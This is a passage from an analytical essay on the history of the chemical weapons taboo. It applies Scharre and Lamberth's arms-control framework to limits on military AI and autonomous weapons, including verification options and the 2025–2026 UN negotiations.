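| Italy, Ethiopia | 15,000 (Soviet estimate); tens of thousands dead (Ethiopian claim) | Both: Italy 3 April 1928, Ethiopia 7 October 1935 | No | Great powers opposed an inquiry |
| Japan, China | No reliable total; 600 reported dead at Ichang | China 24 August 1929; Japan not until 21 May 1970 | Hardly at all | American threat in 1942 |
| Egypt, Yemeni royalists | At least 1,400 dead (alleged) | Egypt 6 December 1928; Yemen not until 17 March 1971 | No | Security Council inactive |
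| Iraq, Iran | About 50,000–100,000 | Both: Iraq 8 September 1931, Iran 5 November 1929 | Not at first; claimed a capability in late 1987 | UN inquiries and condemnation, no penalty |
| Iraq, Iraqi Kurds | 3,200–5,000 dead at Halabja alone | Iraq only; the Kurds had no state | No | No penalty |

In every row the user began against an enemy who could not reply in kind. The table is weaker evidence about law. Only Italy and Iraq attacked another party to the Protocol, so the claim that legal obligation failed to stop gas rests mainly on those two. Tucker's reviewer calls Egypt's conduct a flagrant violation of the Protocol, but on Zanders's reading of it as a contract, Egypt had promised nothing to Yemen. (Many governments already thought by then that the rule bound everyone. The General Assembly had called on all states to observe it in 1966.)

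A list of wars in which gas was used also leaves out the wars in which a defenceless enemy was spared. Price and Tannenwald name several wars without gas in which they see no threat of retaliation, including the Spanish Civil War, Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Some of these examples are doubtful. SIPRI reports that in Korea the Americans feared that the Soviet Union would supply gas to the other side, and in Vietnam they used tear gas on a massive scale. The United States accused the Soviet Union of using gas in Afghanistan. Indochina and Algeria are better examples, although France faced allegations there too, which it denied. So an enemy's inability to retaliate seems to have allowed the use of gas but not made it likely, and something else, whether law, taboo or the limited value of gas against guerrillas, held many governments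 back.

Two episodes fit the pattern badly. According to a Soviet account, German troops pumped gas into quarries in the Crimea where soldiers and civilians were sheltering in May 1942, and searchers later found more than 3,000 bodies. The Soviet Union could have retaliated, even though the people in the quarries could not. The former commander of Germany's chemical troops wrote that orders forbade such attacks. In the second episode, Iraq kept using gas in its 1988 offensives after Iran had announced a chemical capability of its own. Iraq may have disbelieved the announcement, or thought the Iranian stock too small to matter.

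### A rule among "civilized" states

Price and Tannenwald argue instead that the ban developed as a rule of conduct among states that considered themselves civilized, which made gas harder to use against members of the group and easier to use against outsiders. The idea is older than the treaties. SIPRI quotes a sixteenth-century Austrian writer who thought poisonous smoke too murderous for use on Christians but "quite in place against Turks and similar miscreants". In the 1920s Senator David Reed opposed the Protocol because it would stop the United States from gassing "the next savage race" it fought. Italy told the League that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilized nation. In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, used the same language against critics of Iraq's use of gas, telling them, "You are living on a civilized continent."

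The people whom Europeans called uncivilized mostly also lacked chemical industries, so explanations based on contempt and on military weakness predict the same victims. The German–Soviet war separates the two explanations better than most cases. Germany fought it as a war of annihilation against people it regarded as subhuman, yet apart from the alleged Crimean attacks it did not use gas in battle there. Fear of retaliation explains that restraint more easily than shared membership in a group of civilized nations does. Price's account explains other things better, such as why outside governments took so little interest in Ethiopian and Kurdish victims, and why the Protocol bound its parties only toward one another.

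### Do denials show that the taboo is strong?

Price and Tannenwald point out that neither Italy in 1936 nor Iraq in the 1980s defended gas as humane, as Germany had done in the First World War. Italy justified its use of gas as a reprisal. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, when it said that it supported the general ban but had a right to defend its territory. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger, since even its violators no longer challenged the belief that gas was especially odious. Price made the same argument about Syria in 2013, saying that a norm can remain valid when someone breaks it and that observers should look at the violator's excuses and how others respond.

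However, a government that fears only sanctions would also deny using gas, so denial shows that it expects penalties, not that anyone shares the moral judgement. Defenders of the taboo also risk counting every outcome as support if they treat both restraint and use followed by denial as confirming it, so they need to specify what would count against it. An openly declared policy of using gas would, especially if the user called gas humane or ordinary and other governments accepted this. Imitation by other states would too, and Tucker thinks that inconsistent condemnation of gas attacks, together with growing American and Soviet arsenals, helped chemical weapons spread to countries including Egypt, Iraq, North Korea and Syria. Indifference to gas attacks also counts against the taboo, and the Diplomatic Courier's *The Tenuous Taboo* argues that silence over Yemen exposed it as false. Price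 concedes that governments largely ignored Iraq's use of gas at the time, but replies that they later negotiated the much stronger Convention of 1993.

The argument that gas is humane also survived in part. Japan's claim that irritants did no lasting harm is a version of it, and the American position on tear gas comes close. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* raises this concern, arguing that governments protect the taboo by excluding awkward cases from it. Its example is the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, which Russian forces ended with an incapacitating gas that killed at least 125 hostages.

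### Syria and Ukraine

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed about 1,400 people by the American count. The United States threatened air strikes, and under an American–Russian deal Syria joined the 1993 Convention and gave up about 1,300 tons of declared chemicals. Attacks continued, mostly with chlorine, which has too many civilian uses for inspectors to remove. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Convention, blamed the Syrian government for several, including a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The OPCW set up its own team to identify attackers, and in 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights. Inspection probably changed the outcome, since most of the declared stock left the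 country and no later attack killed as many people as Ghouta. Attribution is harder to credit, because the attacks went on after investigators had named the government. They tailed off only after 2018, by which time the United States had twice bombed Syrian targets and the government had retaken most of the territory it was fighting for. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors look for what it had hidden.

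Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Convention, so Ukraine has given up any right to retaliate with chemical weapons. In May 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and had used tear gas as a method of warfare, which the Convention forbids. The OPCW reported in November 2024, and again in February and June 2025, that samples from the Ukrainian front contained the tear gas CS. It did not say who had used it, because Ukraine had asked only for technical help. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services described Russian use of tear gas and chloropicrin as widespread, and the Dutch linked at least three Ukrainian deaths directly to it. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The direct death toll understates the effect, since the gas drives soldiers out of their trenches into conventional fire, much as Japanese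 smoke did in China. Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russian officers and units, but in mid-2025 the Dutch still described the use as intensifying. By then the findings had improved the record but had not visibly changed how Russia fought.

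## From gas to military AI: Scharre and Lamberth's argument tested

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare efforts to restrict gas with several dozen other attempts to restrict weapons, from the medieval crossbow to cluster munitions. They ask why some limits held while others collapsed, and then whether states could keep any limit on military AI. The 2023 journal version, Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same framework and adds a good deal about computer chips.

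Scharre and Lamberth count a limit as successful if states actually hold back, whether or not they have signed an agreement. States must first want the limit, which means that the weapon's perceived horror must outweigh its military value. Horror includes cruel injuries, civilian deaths and the danger that a weapon will upset the political order or set off an arms race. The limit must also be feasible. States need a clear rule, the practical ability to follow it and some way of checking on each other, and it helps if only a few of them have to agree. Military value matters most, which is why states have largely given up gas but kept nuclear weapons, although nuclear weapons are far more horrible.

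### How gas scores

In their summary of past attempts, Scharre and Lamberth rate the 1899 ban on gas shells as a failure, the Geneva Protocol as "largely successful" in restraining battlefield use in the Second World War, and the 1993 Convention as generally successful with some exceptions. (They also rate the separate Hague ban on poison as a success, which is right only if chlorine and phosgene were not poisons.)

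Scharre and Lamberth argue that treaties cannot explain why armies used gas in the First World War but not in the Second, because treaties banned it in both. In 1915 nobody knew what gas could do, and every army wanted a way out of the stalemate. Germany also feared that France would get gas weapons first, perhaps partly because of mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell. By 1939 governments knew that gas would not change the outcome of battles and that the enemy would retaliate with it. Scharre and Lamberth call the result "mutual assured suffering" and describe the Protocol as "a helpful focal point for coordination, but not the decisive factor".

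The claim that governments knew this is too strong. Scharre and Lamberth cite as evidence that Britain planned to gas ports the Germans had captured, not troops landing on the beaches, because explosives seemed more effective there. But General Dill proposed using gas on the beaches, and American generals expected it to work against Japan. A safer claim is that no government was sure enough of a decisive gain to accept the retaliation, which makes deterrence a larger part of the explanation. Scharre and Lamberth come close to this themselves when they point out that gas has military value because the threat alone makes the enemy fight in masks.

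Price and Tannenwald would ask why the threat of reprisals restrained the use of gas but not the bombing of cities. The CNAS framework leads to much the same answer as Schelling's, that "no gas" was a clear line and the limit on bombing was not. Under the framework, armed forces must also be able to keep to the line, and the limit on bombing collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. The framework is less useful for Legro's question of what the armed services wanted. Military culture is not among its criteria, though there is a passing remark that an established weapon acquires bureaucratic advocates. This gap matters for AI because many officers of the period disliked gas, while today's armed forces are investing in AI with some enthusiasm.

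Lamberth and Scharre rely for their general view of reciprocity on a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". His sample covers much more than gas, but it leaves out colonial wars such as Algeria, which are among the better examples of a government sparing an enemy who could not retaliate.

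### "No gas" and "no AI"

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is "likely infeasible", but that states may be able to limit particular uses. They do not predict that states will do so, and they do not name a use that meets all their criteria. They mention nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity as areas scholars have already examined.

Scharre and Lamberth write that a pledge of "no AI" "lacks the clarity of 'no gas'". People disagree about which software counts as AI, and armies use much of it for routine purposes such as predicting when an engine will need repair. Scharre and Lamberth compare the pledge to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization", which would have raised the question of whether a civilian railway could carry troops. Diplomats of that period instead banned particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets and gas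 shells, without banning chemistry.

This is a good reply to the argument that AI is too general to control, but the products of AI are harder to define than a gas shell. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Read literally, that definition covers some defensive guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A treaty would probably have to exempt these guns, allow autonomy against vehicles but not people, or require a human supervisor. Each of these rules is closer to Schelling's "some gas" than to "no gas". The bans on land mines and cluster munitions partly avoided this problem by stating a flat prohibition and putting the exceptions in the definitions, but that took detailed knowledge of weapons that already existed.

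Gas was also easier for governments to control than autonomy may be. It was a separate munition stored in depots, so a government could usually keep it out of a war by not issuing it, and the army could fight much as before. Autonomy in a drone may be a setting on equipment that troops use every day, so a commander under pressure or a faulty update could break a limit on its use without any decision by the government. Lamberth and Scharre warn that limits are hard to keep when forces can break them by accident, and use the bombing of London as their example.

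The comparison with gas is least favourable to AI norms on military value. Scharre and Lamberth write that armies used gas when its value was unknown and stopped once they had learned that it was modest. Military AI in 2026 is closer to gas in 1915 than to gas in 1939. Scharre and Lamberth say that militaries see AI as "game-changing". They expect experience to correct this exaggeration, but warn that armed forces may depend on AI by then. Experience could also confirm AI's value. Governments in the 1920s dreaded both bombers and gas, but bombing became ordinary because air forces found it useful. A drone that can finish its attack after losing its radio link looks closer in usefulness to the bomber than to mustard gas.

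Finally, people can generally tell when they have been gassed, because gas leaves injuries and chemical traces. Investigators may still argue over who used it, as they did at Halabja. But an autonomous strike can leave the same wreckage as one a human pilot directed by radio. The difference lies in the software, or in what an operator did or failed to do hundreds of kilometres away.

### What late detection does to restraint

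The earlier calculation for gas can illustrate how much this matters. The invented values are the same: 3 for a period of mutual restraint, 5 for breaking the limit alone and 1 when both sides break it. In that calculation, the enemy answered a breach after one period. Suppose instead that a breach goes unanswered for *k* periods because nobody has noticed it or nobody can prove it.

The violator then gets 5 in each of the first *k* periods and 1 in each period after that, for a discounted total of (5 − 4*w*ᵏ)/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight on the next period relative to the present one. Restraint is still worth 3/(1 − *w*), so it is at least as good as violation when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*ᵏ, or *w*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

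| Periods before the enemy answers (*k*) | Smallest *w* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

With a delay of three periods, only a government that cares a good deal about the future holds back. A harsher threat partly offsets the delay. If mutual use is worth −3 instead of 1, the condition becomes *w*ᵏ ≥ 0.25, and the required weight at *k* = 3 drops to 0.63. No threat deters a government if the enemy never finds out what it did.

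No one knows how large *k* would be for autonomous weapons. In a long war, both sides capture each other's drones and take them apart, which should keep it fairly small. In peacetime, or for software that never leaves a command centre, it could be very large. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make things worse. A state that wrongly suspects a breach may retaliate against an enemy that was keeping the limit, and this mistake is easier to make with hidden code than it was with gas.

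### Four ways to check

Scharre and Lamberth propose four ways states might verify a limit on AI. The most direct is to let outside inspectors examine weapons and their software. Inspectors could learn how to defeat what they inspect, so states would be reluctant to admit them. Worse, the owner could install different software as soon as the inspectors left. Devices that monitor the code continuously, or code fixed permanently in a chip, might eventually solve this. Scharre and Lamberth add that, under monitoring, a routine update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alarm and look like cheating.

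States could also limit features they can see from outside, such as size, range or payload, rather than software. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. This rule comes closest to the clarity of "no gas", but it also shows how the criteria conflict, because it bans many weapons that raise no concern about AI. In 2022 that may have seemed a modest sacrifice. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes the growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in wars from Ukraine to Africa. By November 2026, few armies in those wars would have given up their small armed drones.

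A third possibility is to regulate behaviour, for example how an uncrewed warship approaches other ships. Neither side would care how the other had programmed its vessel. But an update can change behaviour overnight, and some uses of AI, including those in nuclear command, produce no behaviour that an enemy can observe. Scharre and Lamberth compare this option to the "no cities" rule for bombers, but that rule failed, so the comparison is not encouraging. Regulating behaviour seems better suited to peacetime. As an easy first step, Scharre and Lamberth suggest an agreement on autonomous vessels modelled on the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972.

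The last option is to control computing hardware, which the journal version presents as the most promising. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. The computing power used to train leading models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022, so a state can hardly train one without a large and visible stock of chips. But running a trained model takes far less computing power, and trained models spread. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online in 2023, and open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared 14 months after the original. The computing power needed for a given standard of image recognition, which is much of what a targeting system does, also halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2021.

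Chip controls are also a different kind of policy from the restraint of 1939–45. Lamberth and Scharre want Washington to keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology so that it can limit their access to computing power. One side would be denying a technology to the other, and the history of gas offers no precedent for that succeeding. In 1925 smaller states rejected controls on gas exports because the controls would have left them without the means to retaliate. China has a similar reason to build its own chip industry, and Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge that export controls could speed this up.

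### Wording a ban in advance

The delegates in 1899 banned gas in projectiles, but Germany later released it from cylinders. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a pre-emptive ban should describe what a weapon is meant to do, since nobody can predict the technical details. Their model is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on their power. For autonomous weapons, a similar rule might prohibit any system intended to attack people without a human decision, regardless of its platform or software.

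The lesson needs qualifying, because the 1899 declaration also tested purpose, through its "sole object" clause, and Germany got round that too. The laser protocol closes this gap by covering weapons for which blinding is the sole combat function or "one of their combat functions". An AI rule would need equally careful wording, since almost any autonomous weapon will have other uses and a mode in which a human approves each shot.

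Purpose is also difficult to prove. A government can say that it built a system to attack tanks, and its code may not show otherwise. Defining the ban by effect avoids arguments about motive, but outsiders cannot see whether a human made the decision to kill. The laser ban may have succeeded simply because armies gave up very little, since they could still dazzle an enemy temporarily. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work the CNAS framework partly builds on, argued as early as 2015 that the laser ban was a poor precedent for autonomous weapons.

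### A no-first-use rule for AI

States could copy the Geneva Protocol more closely. Each could develop and store autonomous weapons but would promise to use them only against an enemy who had used them first. This approach has some merit. The delegates of 1925 settled for a ban on use because they could not separate war chemicals from commercial ones, and military software is at least as hard to separate from civilian software.

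But the promise depends on knowing who used the weapons first. If neither side can tell an autonomous strike from a piloted one, each can accuse the other and claim a right to reply. The weapons would be ordinary drones with one function switched off, rather than stocks held in depots, so restraint could collapse everywhere within hours of a single accusation. The rule would also do nothing for people without such weapons, and the usual victims of gas were people who had no gas of their own.

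Retaliation in kind hardly makes sense for nuclear command, where the fear is that a state's own system will misread a warning or hurry its leaders into a launch. A government that automates its command in reply to a rival adds a second system that can fail, without punishing the rival. A state therefore has reasons to hold back whatever others do, and an unconditional promise fits better than a conditional one. Lamberth and Scharre cite the statement on human control over nuclear weapons in the 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review as an example. Other governments cannot verify such a promise, but a state that makes one loses little by keeping it.

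A ban on using a weapon does not prevent harm from developing or stockpiling it. The mustard gas at Bari injured people although nobody had used it as a weapon, and the Allies had broken no rule by shipping it there. AI widens this gap. Lamberth and Scharre point out that large general-purpose models can help people carry out cyber, chemical or biological attacks even if nobody designed them for that. Someone can steal such a model, or its maker can release it, even if every government keeps its promises about battlefield use. Preventing this takes security requirements and rules on training. The Protocol is no guide to these because it left states free to develop and stockpile the weapons it covered.

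### Negotiations in 2025 and 2026

Most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on them (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). On 29 October 2026, the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, in favour of moving to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

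The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also produced the laser ban. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining these weapons. In November the members met in Geneva to decide what to do with it. The chair of the relevant committee had proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

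They did not get that far. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. By about two in the morning it no longer committed states to a treaty, only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the first had become "elaborate" and the second had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same result: states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while allowing that the glass might be half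 empty.

By the CNAS criteria, the no votes from the United States and Russia matter more than the 163 yes votes. Timing also matters, and activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had already been used, though not widely. If so, a ban adopted in 2028 would hardly be pre-emptive.

States disagree more about AI in nuclear command. In November 2025 the same committee approved a resolution on its risks by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A United Nations press release gives the vote as 118 to 9. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

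An understanding between Washington and Beijing would need only two governments to agree, and Lamberth and Scharre thought in 2023 that joint leadership by the two could shape what other countries expected. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account of the talks was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Enemies in the Second World War kept to "no gas" without negotiating during the war, but they knew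 what the line was from the Protocol's text and public threats. Neither government has published anything to show whether taking part means approving each target or only switching the system on.
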